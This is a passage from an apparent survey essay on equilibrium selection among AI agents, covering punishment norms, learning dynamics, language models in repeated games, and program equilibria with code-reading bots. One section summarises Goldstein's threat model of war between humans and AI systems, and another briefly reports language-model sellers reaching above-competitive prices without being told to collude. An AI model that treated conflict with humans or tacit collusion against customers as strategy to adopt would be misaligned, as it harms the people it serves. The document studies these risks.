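Shared expectations can also sustain harmful norms. Suppose obeying a norm lowers each member's payoff by 2 per round and benefits nobody. Members take 5 from anyone who breaks the norm or fails to join in punishing a breaker. If punishing lowers a member's payoff by less than 5, each member does best to obey and to punish, whatever the norm requires. While everyone obeys, nobody has to punish, so enforcement lowers payoffs by almost nothing.

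Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, stated this conclusion in the title of their 1992 modelling paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. The hundred dials are an extreme example of this.

Experiments suggest that people sometimes punish those who help their group. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had participants in many countries play a game in which each could contribute to a common fund and then pay to punish other members of the group. In some places, participants often punished those who had contributed generously, and the chance to punish then did much less to increase cooperation. In *Peer Punishment Promotes Enforcement of Bad Social Norms* (2017), Abbink and co-authors used a fund that destroyed value, so each contribution hurt both the contributor and the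 group. Participants contributed more when they could punish one another.

Neither experiment shows people trapped for long in an equilibrium as bad as 99 degrees, but both weaken the objection to the dial game that nobody would punish a person for helping. Participants had to pay to punish, which an idealised agent would do only if it had something to gain later.

### Removing the limits one at a time

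Removing human limits mostly enlarges the set of equilibria, and only some of the changes make a good equilibrium easier to reach. The table covers six differences one at a time, although real agents would differ from humans in several ways at once.

| Human trait | Effect of its removal on the set of equilibria | Effect on the choice among them |
|---|---|---|
| Short memory | Adds some | Weakens one pressure toward the best outcome |
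| Frequent errors | Adds some | Makes the starting point more important |
| Weak commitment | Adds some in the Prisoner's Dilemma, removes some in the Stag Hunt | Favours whoever commits first |
| Hidden intentions | Adds some if agents can react in time | Helps when interests agree |
| Shared culture | None | Makes it harder |
| Costly punishment | Adds good and bad ones | Protects the existing norm, whatever it is |

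**Memory.** Permanent defection and tit-for-tat can account for about 80% of what Dal Bó and Fréchette observed among experienced players, and neither strategy requires remembering more than one move. Equilibria in short-memory strategies remain equilibria when agents can remember more. If everyone else reacts only to the last few rounds, an agent with perfect recall has a best response that also depends only on those rounds. Better memory does let her use longer records, for example to punish a third offence more heavily than a first.

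Records matter most among strangers. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite an experiment by Duffy and Ochs in which cooperation rose with experience between fixed partners but not between changing ones. If all agents could consult a complete record of each other's behaviour, a stranger could punish a defector as easily as the victim could. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of theoretical models, Wolitzky (2022) likewise emphasises that cooperation depends on what agents know and on which rewards and punishments are feasible. But when one outcome is best for everybody, agents' suspicion that others might forget can help them reach it, and perfect memory removes that help.

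Mistakes can destroy a good equilibrium. Suppose 16 people in the minimum-effort game all intend to choose 7, but each has a 5% chance of slipping and choosing 1. The chance that none of the other 15 slips is only 46%, so choosing 7 earns 66 cents on average, less than the 70 cents from choosing 1. If the chance of a slip falls to 1%, choosing 7 earns about $1.13 on average, and everyone choosing 7 is an equilibrium again. More reliable agents could therefore cooperate in groups where humans could not. But the same reliability also keeps them in a bad equilibrium once they are in one.

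**Commitment.** If one hunter binds herself to hunt stag and the other sees this before he chooses, his best response is to hunt stag too, which eliminates the hare equilibrium. In Chicken, the first driver to bind herself to going straight gets 7 and the other gets 2, but if both bind themselves simultaneously, they crash. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional commitment to cooperate doesn't help, because the other player would exploit it. A commitment to cooperate if and only if the other player has made the same commitment makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, even in a single round. Agents that can read each other's code may be able to make such conditional commitments. People approximate them with contracts and reputations, which take resources to maintain and don't cover every case.

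**Visible intentions.** Seeing clearly what other players intend to do would be more useful than seeing what they have already done. In some of the minimum-effort sessions, the experimenters announced every participant's effort instead of only the lowest, and this seems to have made little difference. A full list of past efforts doesn't reassure players when many of those efforts are low. But a hunter who sees that her partner is about to hunt stag no longer needs to trust him. Transparency also helps enforcers, however. Two prisoners planning to turn down their dials would find each other more easily, but the other 98 might see the plan too and threaten punishment before the two acted.

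**Shared culture.** Culture affects which equilibrium players expect, but not which outcomes are equilibria, as long as payoffs already include everything the players care about. Copies of one AI system might have more in common than any two humans, and could reasonably expect to find the same option salient. That would help them coordinate in the Stag Hunt and in naming the same number, but not in deciding which copy should swerve in Chicken. Systems with different designs might have less in common than people do, and would then have to develop conventions through experience or receive them from a designer.

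**Losses from punishing.** Suppose that after a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can reduce the other's payoff by 4 without lowering her own. A threat to punish defection is then credible, and it makes mutual cooperation a subgame perfect equilibrium, because a defector would end up with 5 − 4 = 1 instead of 3. But the power to punish can equally well support an equilibrium in which the first player cooperates and the second defects. The first player accepts a payoff of 0 because defecting would leave her with 1 − 4 = −3. If punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff even slightly and the game ends there, neither threat is credible and both equilibria disappear. Humans who punish out of anger are a partial exception, since their satisfaction may outweigh the loss.

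### What humans and AI systems might not share

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the idea of focal points to conflict between humans and AI systems. His wider argument is about why the two sides might fight when a bargain would be better for both, but he uses focal points to discuss how far a war would go once it had begun. He treats the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side limits itself, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, restraint is worthwhile for a side that thinks the other is at least 50% likely to show restraint, so a modest change in expectations could change the outcome in either direction.

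Human enemies have had conspicuous lines at which they could stop. Goldstein takes several examples from Schelling, including coastlines, national borders, and the distinctions between soldiers and civilians and between nuclear and other weapons. He argues that many of these lines would mean little in a war with AI systems, which might have no civilians, cities or territory, and which biological weapons could not harm. The systems' data centres might be in human cities, so humans could not attack the data centres without endangering the cities. Tit-for-tat is also difficult, because it requires a response that both sides recognise as equivalent to the original action.

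The argument combines two problems. The first is that both sides may want to stop somewhere but not expect the same stopping place. AI systems trained on human writing would know about coastlines and the Geneva Conventions, and this common knowledge of human history could well solve that problem. The second is that the AI side may have nothing comparable to lose. If AI systems have no civilians, humans cannot offer to spare them in return, and a rule that protects human civilians may give the AI side no reason to comply. Restraint is then not a best response to restraint, so the game is no longer the stag hunt in Goldstein's table, and mutual restraint is not an equilibrium that a focal point could select.

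Each of Goldstein's proposed remedies works better on one problem than the other. A clear division between civilian and military AI systems would create a recognisable line and give each side something to protect. A published list matching each human city with a particular computing cluster would do the same. Goldstein adapts this idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed "price lists" for nuclear war in 1955. Giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, would supply a border. This would help only if the systems valued the territory, and Goldstein notes that they may care little about land.

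Goldstein also suggests making it harder for AI systems to coordinate with each other, by building them with a wide range of designs so that they think in different ways. He cites Schelling's case of one man with six bullets facing a mob of twenty, who cannot overpower him unless they act together. The proposal would remove focal points among AI systems to protect humans, but the systems might then also fail to coordinate when humans need them to. The proposal is weaker against very powerful systems, since Goldstein limits his argument to AI with roughly human-level power and says that models of strategic conflict stop applying when one side is dramatically stronger.

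## Which equilibria present AI agents reach

Researchers have placed two kinds of AI system in games with several equilibria, and neither reliably reaches the best one. Reinforcement learners usually start with no knowledge of the game and learn by trial and error, while language models have already been trained on a lot of text about such games and about people.

### Learners that follow their own payoff

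A policy-gradient learner, the standard kind of reinforcement learner in this research, has parameters that set the probability of each of its actions. After each batch of play, it adjusts these parameters slightly to raise its own average payoff, treating the other players' current behaviour as fixed.

In the Stag Hunt with the payoffs used so far, suppose the other hunter chooses stag with probability q. A learner's payoff changes at a rate of 4q − 3 as she raises her own probability of hunting stag, so she hunts it more often if q is above 3/4 and less often if q is below. If two such learners adjust their probabilities directly, in small steps and at the same speed, they both end up hunting stag whenever their starting probabilities add up to more than 1.5. For example, a pair that starts at 0.9 and 0.7 ends up hunting stag, but a pair that starts at 0.7 and 0.7 ends up hunting hare.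 Only one in eight possible starting pairs leads to stag.

The learner wrongly treats the other hunter as fixed, when he is learning too. Let η be his learning rate, and let p and q be her and his probabilities of hunting stag. If she raises p slightly, his next step toward stag grows by 4η times that amount, and each unit increase in q raises her expected payoff by 4p. A learner who accounts for this effect adds 16ηp to her ordinary gradient, 4q − 3. With η = 0.05 and both hunters at 0.7, the ordinary gradient is −0.2 and the extra term is 0.56, so both move toward stag. Two such learners with equal starting probabilities reach stag from anywhere above 0.625, compared with 0.75 for ordinary learners.

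*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) studies Meta-MAPG, a more general method of this kind that looks ahead over several learning steps. The paper splits Meta-MAPG's update into three parts: the ordinary policy gradient, a correction for how the agent's present behaviour affects its own later learning, and a correction for how that behaviour affects its peers' learning. The first two vanish at a Nash equilibrium, but the peer correction generally does not, so it can change which starting points lead to which equilibrium.

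The correction helps only if it pulls the agents back toward the target equilibrium from every nearby direction, which Shcherbinin and colleagues state as an alignment condition. If ordinary learning pulls with strength μ and the correction adds a pull of μ_M, weighted by λ, the region from which they can guarantee convergence has a radius roughly proportional to μ + λμ_M. The full basin of attraction may extend well beyond that region, so the theorem does not by itself prove that the basin grows. The correction also moves the point where learning comes to rest by an amount roughly proportional to λ, so the researchers propose phasing it out once the agents are in the right basin.

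Their experiments show how often 100 runs of each method ended in cooperation:

| Method | Stag Hunt | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning correction only | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning correction only | 42% | 32% |
| With both corrections | 42% | 37% |

The peer correction thus accounts for nearly all of the improvement. In the Stag Hunt, the team tried 441 evenly spaced starting points, and the full method turned 72 from failure to success and none from success to failure. Taking larger ordinary steps did not have this effect. A stronger correction raised the share of successful starts to about 63%, but at the strength used in the table, most runs still ended at the hare equilibrium.

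The evidence is much weaker for agents that use neural networks. In a neural version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every method led to mutual defection. The methods' results differed only in a cooking game in which neither cook could make soup alone, and the peer-aware agents' higher average in that game came from one run out of 25.

The alignment condition can also fail in very simple games. In Chicken, a driver who swerves more often gives the other a reason to swerve less, so the peer correction pushes both drivers toward going straight. With η = 0.05, two identical peer-aware drivers who start with the same probability of swerving end up swerving 37% of the time, compared with 67% in the mixed equilibrium, and crash in 39% of rounds instead of 11%. Anticipating each other's learning, which helps players who want the same equilibrium, can therefore make things worse when they want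 different ones.

### Language models as players

Language models enter games with expectations learned from their training text. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested models in games of a fixed length with each other, with simple programmed strategies and with people. The models did well in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where self-interest is rewarded, and worse in games that require coordination. The first version of the paper (2023) lists the models as GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

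In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, if the other player defected even once, GPT-4 defected from then on. This strategy, called grim trigger, works badly when players make mistakes. If two such players each defect by accident in 1% of rounds, their cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average and never returns.

GPT-4 also struggled with the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. Taking turns is an easy and fair solution, but GPT-4 did not adapt to a partner who alternated. Changes to the prompt helped, such as asking it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. GPT-4 therefore failed at least partly because it did not apply what it could already work out.

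When current models cooperate, they may be reproducing human habits. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments in game theory* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models match the overall pattern of human cooperation in experiments, even without instructions to play particular characters. To the extent that a model's cooperation comes from human writing, it is weak evidence of what a much more capable agent would do if it worked out its own strategy.

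### Which strategies take over a population

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested strategies that language models wrote for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. He asked each of four models for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. He did this with three prompts: a default prompt that described the game openly, a "prose" prompt that disguised it as a real situation such as a trade negotiation, and a "refine" prompt that had the model criticise and rewrite its default strategies. A model from the same company then turned each strategy into a program. (The programs could react to each other's moves but could not read each other's code.)

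The programs competed in populations of 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. At each step, one agent reproduced and its copy replaced another agent. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce. A run ended when all 12 agents had the same attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar ran this process, which biologists call a Moran process, 500 times for each condition. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with all agents aggressive, all cooperative and all neutral, in that order. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

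| Model and prompt | Equal start | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, default | 2 / 49 / 49 | 12 / 47 / 41 | 60 / 23 / 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prose | 5 / 48 / 47 | 32 / 38 / 30 | 64 / 17 / 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, refine | 23 / 39 / 38 | 59 / 22 / 20 | 62 / 23 / 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, default | 2 / 49 / 48 | 24 / 38 / 38 | 61 / 23 / 16 |
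| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prose | 24 / 47 / 30 | 65 / 19 / 16 | 77 / 9 / 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, refine | 21 / 47 / 32 | 56 / 22 / 22 | 73 / 13 / 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default | 14 / 42 / 45 | 36 / 32 / 32 | 63 / 20 / 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prose | 19 / 43 / 38 | 60 / 21 / 20 | 70 / 12 / 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, refine | 27 / 40 / 33 | 62 / 18 / 20 | 66 / 18 / 16 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, default | 2 / 53 / 45 | 22 / 38 / 40 | 52 / 25 / 23 |
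| GPT-5.4 Mini, prose | 12 / 45 / 43 | 46 / 28 / 26 | 66 / 16 / 18 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, refine | 4 / 70 / 26 | 28 / 46 / 26 | 60 / 19 / 20 |
| Pure chance | 33 / 33 / 33 | 67 / 17 / 17 | 67 / 17 / 17 |

Without errors, aggressive strategies took over less often than chance would predict in every case, even when they started with eight of the 12 agents. Errors removed most of this disadvantage. When each move had a 10% chance of flipping, aggression took over more often from an equal start in all 12 cases, and in three cases it took over from a majority start more often than chance would predict. Many cooperative strategies retaliate, so an accidental defection can set off a series of deliberate ones.

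The difference between cooperative and neutral endings means little, at least for the default strategies. Neutral strategies cooperated with cooperative ones in at least 94% of moves, so the two earned nearly the same, and which of them took over was largely chance.

An aggressive ending is not always a bad outcome either, because "aggressive" describes the instruction the model received, not how its strategies behaved. The clearest case is Claude, where refining the strategies raised the share of aggressive endings from 2% to 23% with an equal start, and from 12% to 59% with an aggressive majority. Refining also raised what the aggressive strategies earned against each other from 1.00 to 2.43 a round, where full cooperation earns 3. They won more often partly because they had become much more cooperative.

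Zúñiga Bolívar found that the company behind a model predicted the results better than anything else he measured, but he warns against treating it as the cause. Each strategy was both written and programmed by one company's model, he generated only one set of strategies per model and prompt, and the two Google models differed considerably. OpenAI's model was the most cooperative of four in his study but the least cooperative of three in an experiment he cites by Vallinder and Hughes, which used a different game and older models.

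### How language models settle on a convention

No member of these populations changed strategy during a run. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), by contrast, studied populations whose members adapt to each other. In each interaction, two of the 24 agents each picked a name from the same list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see only its own last five interactions and did not know it belonged to a group.

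Every population settled on a single name. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within 15 rounds, while Llama-2-70b-Chat, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. Agreement on any name was an equilibrium, and since every name gave the same payoff, no equilibrium was better than another.

The winning name was not random, however, and tests of individual agents could not always predict it. When Llama 3.1 agents chose between Q and M with no history, they picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. A bias appeared after two interactions. Agents that had played M and then Q, failing to match both times, chose M next 85% of the time, while agents that had played Q and then M, also failing both times, chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this accumulated until the population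 usually settled on M. A developer who tests one copy of a model at a time could miss a similar bias toward a harmful convention.

Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always used the other name. The share of committed agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and which name was in use. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker name without any committed agents. Experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%.

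The low figures do not show that a few committed cooperators could move a population out of a bad equilibrium, because in the naming game an agent that switches names risks only a mismatch, and the other name is just as good. In a stag hunt with best-responding agents, committed agents would have to exceed three quarters of the population to move it from hare to stag, while slightly over a quarter could move it from stag to hare.

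Teams of language models that share a task can also fail to coordinate when their agents follow different conventions, such as when one expects to divide up the work and another expects to debate it. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rewarding each agent for keeping some randomness in its choices. If this reward is strong enough relative to the agents' influence on each other, only one equilibrium remains. The paper's methods beat comparable ones by an average of 4.3 and 8.5 percentage points in reasoning and planning tests.

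A unique equilibrium is not necessarily a good one, though. Suppose the reward for randomness leads each stag hunter to choose stag with probability 1/(1 + e^(3 − 4q)), where q is the probability that the other does. In the only equilibrium, each hunts stag about 6% of the time, which is close to the worse outcome where both always hunt hare.

### Would more capable models do better?

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that scaling will not be enough to eliminate such failures. The paper defines "cooperation" as the process through which a society selects beneficial equilibria and avoids harmful ones. It calls AI development "solipsistic" when developers treat the world as unaffected by the agent, assume that deployment will resemble training, and treat other agents as patterns to predict instead of as players who respond.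 The paper argues that most current development fits this description, because companies train language models on fixed text, then against a fixed model of human preferences, and test them on benchmarks that do not react.

Trivedi and colleagues' main argument is about what happens after deployment. Training might make an agent slightly better at exploiting a regularity in how others behave, which would raise its payoff by 1 if they carried on as before. But if they respond in a way that reduces its payoff by 1.5, the improvement leaves the agent 0.5 worse off overall. Trivedi and colleagues call this self-undermining. In their opening example, competing AI systems make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users, restaurants respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables.

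They prove that self-undermining occurs if the others' responses harm the agent and are strong enough. This is plausible when agents exploit each other. It is much less plausible in a Stag Hunt, because when one agent hunts stag more often, the others respond by doing the same, which benefits the first agent. The result also concerns only the agent's own payoff, so it does not show that the group will end in a worse equilibrium.

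Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a sufficiently capable agent could predict how everyone would respond, because a prediction can change the behaviour it is about, and agents who model each other's models face a regress that they have to cut off somewhere. Even idealised agents that escape the regress by using reflective oracles can end up in a bad equilibrium. This supports the paper's conclusion better than the regress does.

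The experimental evidence is mixed. Trivedi and colleagues cite Akata's results, but those come from models as old as GPT-4, so they cannot show that the failures persist with scale. In Zúñiga Bolívar's equal-start condition, default strategies ended aggressive in 2% of runs for GPT-5.4 Mini and 14% for the earlier ChatGPT-4o. Claude's figure barely changed between versions. But he also reports that Willis and colleagues found worse outcomes with newer models in populations of hundreds of agents.

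Pricing experiments also complicate the thesis. Trivedi and colleagues cite work in which language-model agents arrived at prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. They count this as a bad equilibrium, but it is a cooperative one for the sellers. Agents built in the way the paper criticises can therefore cooperate with each other, though this does not benefit customers.

Some training already uses opponents that adapt. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. In SPIRAL, language models improve by playing zero-sum games against each other. They get no practice in selecting equilibria, because it makes no difference which equilibrium they choose in such games. MARSHAL also includes cooperative games and is a better counterexample, although a model that learns by playing itself may still be unprepared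 for partners with other conventions.

A direct test would compare models of different ability, all trained only on fixed data, as they play with unfamiliar partners who adapt to them. In each game, the better equilibrium would also have to be the riskier one. If the more capable models reached it more often, and equally capable models with experience of adaptive partners did no better, that would be strong evidence against the thesis. The experimenters would have to define success beforehand, because the paper defines cooperation as a process in society, and its defenders could otherwise credit any good result to the surrounding institutions instead of to the models.

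### From small games to superintelligent agents

We cannot use these experiments to estimate how often superintelligent agents would reach a good equilibrium. The experimenters fixed the players, options and payoffs, but superintelligent agents might be able to change all three. In the two population studies, each population also came from a single model, whereas different developers might build the superintelligent agents.

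The language models may also have done well partly because they recognised a famous game. When Zúñiga Bolívar disguised the Prisoner's Dilemma, aggressive endings became more common for all four models. With an aggressive majority, for example, they rose from 24% to 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This evidence is only suggestive, because turning a strategy for trade talks into one for the Prisoner's Dilemma may have added problems. But superintelligent agents would face many situations that no textbook describes, and good results in a textbook game are weak evidence of how well they would do in those situations.

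Results that follow from a game's payoffs are more likely to apply to superintelligent agents than results that depend on a particular model's habits. A policy-gradient learner that calculates every step perfectly still ends at hare if both hunters start at 0.7, so better optimisation alone does not help it. A superintelligent agent would probably anticipate how the other hunter learns rather than treat him as fixed, which should make stag easier to reach. In Chicken, however, the same foresight gives each driver a reason to hold out for the other to swerve.

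## What changes when agents can read each other's code

An AI system is a program, so another AI system could in principle read its code before dealing with it. People, by contrast, have to judge each other's intentions from words, reputation and past behaviour. If agents can read each other's code, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but so do many worse outcomes.

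### Programs as players

In a program game, each player submits a computer program to play for her. Each program receives the source code of the other programs and then chooses an action, and the actions determine the payoffs as in the original game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so no player can gain by submitting a different program. The programs play only once, and each does what its code specifies even if that lowers its player's payoff, so any threat in the code is credible.

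The simplest cooperative program checks whether the other program is identical to itself, cooperates if so, and defects if not. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If only one does, the other player faces defection and gets at most 1.

This equilibrium is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that both programs defect if one copy contains an extra comment, or if one player writes the program in C++ and the other in Python. The players therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand, which is itself a coordination problem.

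### Cooperation by proof

A more flexible program, called FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit it, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. A player who faces FairBot can therefore get at most 3, which she gets by cooperating if FairBot can prove that she will.

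It is less obvious that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Each seems to be waiting for proof that the other will cooperate, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch reports that the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked all got the answer wrong at first. The two programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which states that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here, P is the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

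1. If P is provable, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true.
2. This follows directly from the programs' code, so the proof system can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the proof system can then prove P.
4. Each FairBot finds such a proof and cooperates.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. The proof system can check that proof, so it can prove that L is provable, and together with L this gives a proof of P. The theorem assumes that if P is provable then P is true, so P is true. This shows that if L is provable, then P, which is what L states. So L has a proof, and P follows.

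Real programs cannot search forever, so Critch proved a version of the theorem for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length. Two FairBots cooperate if the limit is high enough, and defect if it is too low for them to complete any proof. His result also covers programs that are not identical, provided each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will cooperate.

The same kind of reasoning can lead to defection. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect looks more trusting than FairBot. But two such programs both defect, because they prove each other's defection just as two FairBots prove each other's cooperation. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) show in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that, in their proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout two programs also swaps them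 in the outcome. They use this symmetry to prove that FairBot defects against the more trusting program while that program cooperates. Logic therefore does not favour cooperation, and the programmer selects the outcome by choosing which statement the program tries to prove.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also simulate the other program, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. The "ε-grounded" FairBot avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result.

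When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates without simulating. That takes 1/ε program runs on average, or 20 if ε is 0.05. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies the program it simulated, so both players' programs always cooperate.

A player who submits a program that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of

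5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

This is less than the 3 from cooperation if ε is below 0.5. A program that mixes the two actions can do slightly better, however. If it cooperates with probability c, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, and the mixing player averages

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)c − (1 − ε)c².

This is highest at c = 1 only if ε is at most 1/3, so two of these programs are an equilibrium in this game only under that condition. At ε = 0.4, for example, a player who cooperates five times in six averages about 3.02. The condition is easy to meet, since lowering ε only adds computing time.

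### A folk theorem for a single round

These programs are all designed for mutual cooperation, but other programs can support many other outcomes in equilibrium. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the term "program equilibrium", proved a folk theorem for program games. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) restate it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, a set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if each player gets at least her minimax value and the players can produce those payoffs by choosing their actions independently, at random if necessary.

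For example, suppose the second player's program tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate when it faces the first player's program, and defects against any other. The first player's program cooperates with that program and defects against any other. The second player then averages 4 and the first averages 1.5. The first player is exploited, but any other program would get her at most 1. In the repeated game, only a patient player would accept this arrangement, whereas here her patience doesn't matter because there is only one round.

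Transparency can also create terrible equilibria in games that had none. When the prisoners can't read each other's code, the only equilibrium in a single round of the hundred-dial game is 30 degrees. Suppose they can, and each submits a program that sets her dial to 99 if all the other programs are identical to it, and to 100 otherwise. If one prisoner submits a different program, the other 99 dials go to 100. The best she can do is set her own dial to 30, which makes the temperature 99.3 degrees instead of 99. No prisoner gains by deviating alone, so 99 degrees is an equilibrium even in a single round.

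Duclaux and colleagues note that every pure equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium in the program game, because players can always submit programs that ignore the other's code. Two players who submit "always defect" are in equilibrium, as are two hunters who submit "always hunt hare". In Chicken, both drivers swerving becomes an equilibrium, because their programs can be written to drive straight at anyone who submits a different program. But each driver can still prefer an equilibrium in which only the other swerves.

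Reading code thus makes cooperation possible without selecting it. If one player submits FairBot and the other submits the coin-tossing program, hoping for 4, both programs defect and each player gets 1. (Programs of this kind also allow "safe Pareto improvements", changes to the players' instructions that leave nobody worse off, which matter most when several designers each choose an agent.)

The Stag Hunt is a partial exception. Consider a program that hunts stag if it can prove that the other program will, and hunts hare otherwise. It gets 4 or 3 and never 0, so a player who submits it can't do worse than by always hunting hare. Code-reading therefore removes the risk of hunting stag alone, which made hare attractive. Both hunting hare is still an equilibrium, but a player has reason to switch to this program if there is any chance that it will meet one it can prove will hunt stag. FairBot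 offers no such guarantee in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because against a program that always cooperates it gets 3, while a constant defector gets 5.

### Programs that recognise each other

Players who want to cooperate may still worry that their programs use different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that this matters less than one might expect. It studied FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot and two other proof-based programs. The first of these two cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's. The second, PrudentBot, also requires proof that the other program would defect against a constant defector, which lets it exploit programs that cooperate with everyone.

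Any two of these four programs cooperate, and each pair is an equilibrium. When FairBot meets ε-grounded FairBot, for instance, FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other will. The other either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's action. This is almost the same as FairBot facing a copy of itself, so Löb's theorem applies again.

This has two limits. First, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with a constant defector with probability ε, so PrudentBot will defect against it if PrudentBot requires a probability of defection above 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05, PrudentBot can require 95% but not 96%. Second, the range of ε that works depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld used a payoff of 4 for defecting against a cooperator, which makes ε-grounded FairBot an equilibrium program for any ε up to 2/3. With a payoff of 5, ε has to be smaller.

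The copy-matching program doesn't cooperate with any of the four. Designers who want mutual cooperation can therefore choose among several methods without agreeing on the code, as long as they avoid exact matching. The result does not help designers who disagree about how to divide the gains, because all four programs are built for equal cooperation.

Agents may also cooperate if they can see only how similar they are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each player submits a threshold, and her agent cooperates if its measured difference from the other agent is at most that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. Each player again gets 3 from mutual cooperation, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4.

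Suppose both thresholds are 1, so both agents always cooperate. If one player lowers hers to 0.9, her agent defects 20% of the time and the other agent defects 10% of the time. She gains 0.2 from her own defections and loses 0.3 from the other agent's, so the change isn't worthwhile. (If defecting against a cooperator paid 5, it would be.)

In this example, every equilibrium in which anyone cooperates has equal thresholds, so the lopsided outcomes disappear. Many equilibria remain, from permanent defection to full cooperation, but only one is Pareto efficient. The paper proves a similar result for a class of symmetric games if the measure of similarity meets certain conditions. However, it also proves a folk theorem. With a suitably contrived measure, one player can always cooperate in equilibrium while the other cooperates only two thirds of the time. Whoever chooses the measure can therefore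 influence which equilibria exist.

The researchers also had agents learn in this setting. Agents that started at random and took turns responding to each other usually ended in mutual defection. Agents reached partial cooperation when the researchers first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents.

### Simulating several players at once

Simulation becomes harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. With ε = 0.05 that is 1.9, so the number of simulations can grow forever. Simulating one randomly chosen player avoids this but provides less information.

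Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-player game. Players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 or keep 8 for themselves, and player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If players 2 and 3 both give and player 1 takes nothing, everyone gets 6. If player 2 stops giving, the others can reduce her payoff to 5 only if player 3 also stops giving and player 1 takes 3 from her. When player 1's program simulates player 2's and the result is that player 2 keeps the 8, it cannot distinguish whether player 2 is defecting or punishing player 3 for defecting, so it cannot determine which of them to punish.

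Cooper and colleagues' solution gives all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation to run. Each simulated program receives the sequence with some of its first entries removed, so it runs fewer levels and the process ends. The programs can then reconstruct a whole history of play and respond to it as in a repeated game. With shared randomness, they can support any feasible payoffs that give every player more than her minimax value.

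Without shared randomness, similar programs still achieve cooperation in the three-player example, but programs that rely only on simulation cannot support every equilibrium covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. The equilibria this excludes are not specifically the bad ones.

The players could also watch a simulation together. In Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), a device shows two agents a simulation of themselves playing the game. Before they act, the simulated agents see a simulation of themselves too, and so on. At each level there is a small chance, such as 1%, that the device shows no simulation and the agents have to act immediately. Only the real agents' actions affect the payoffs.

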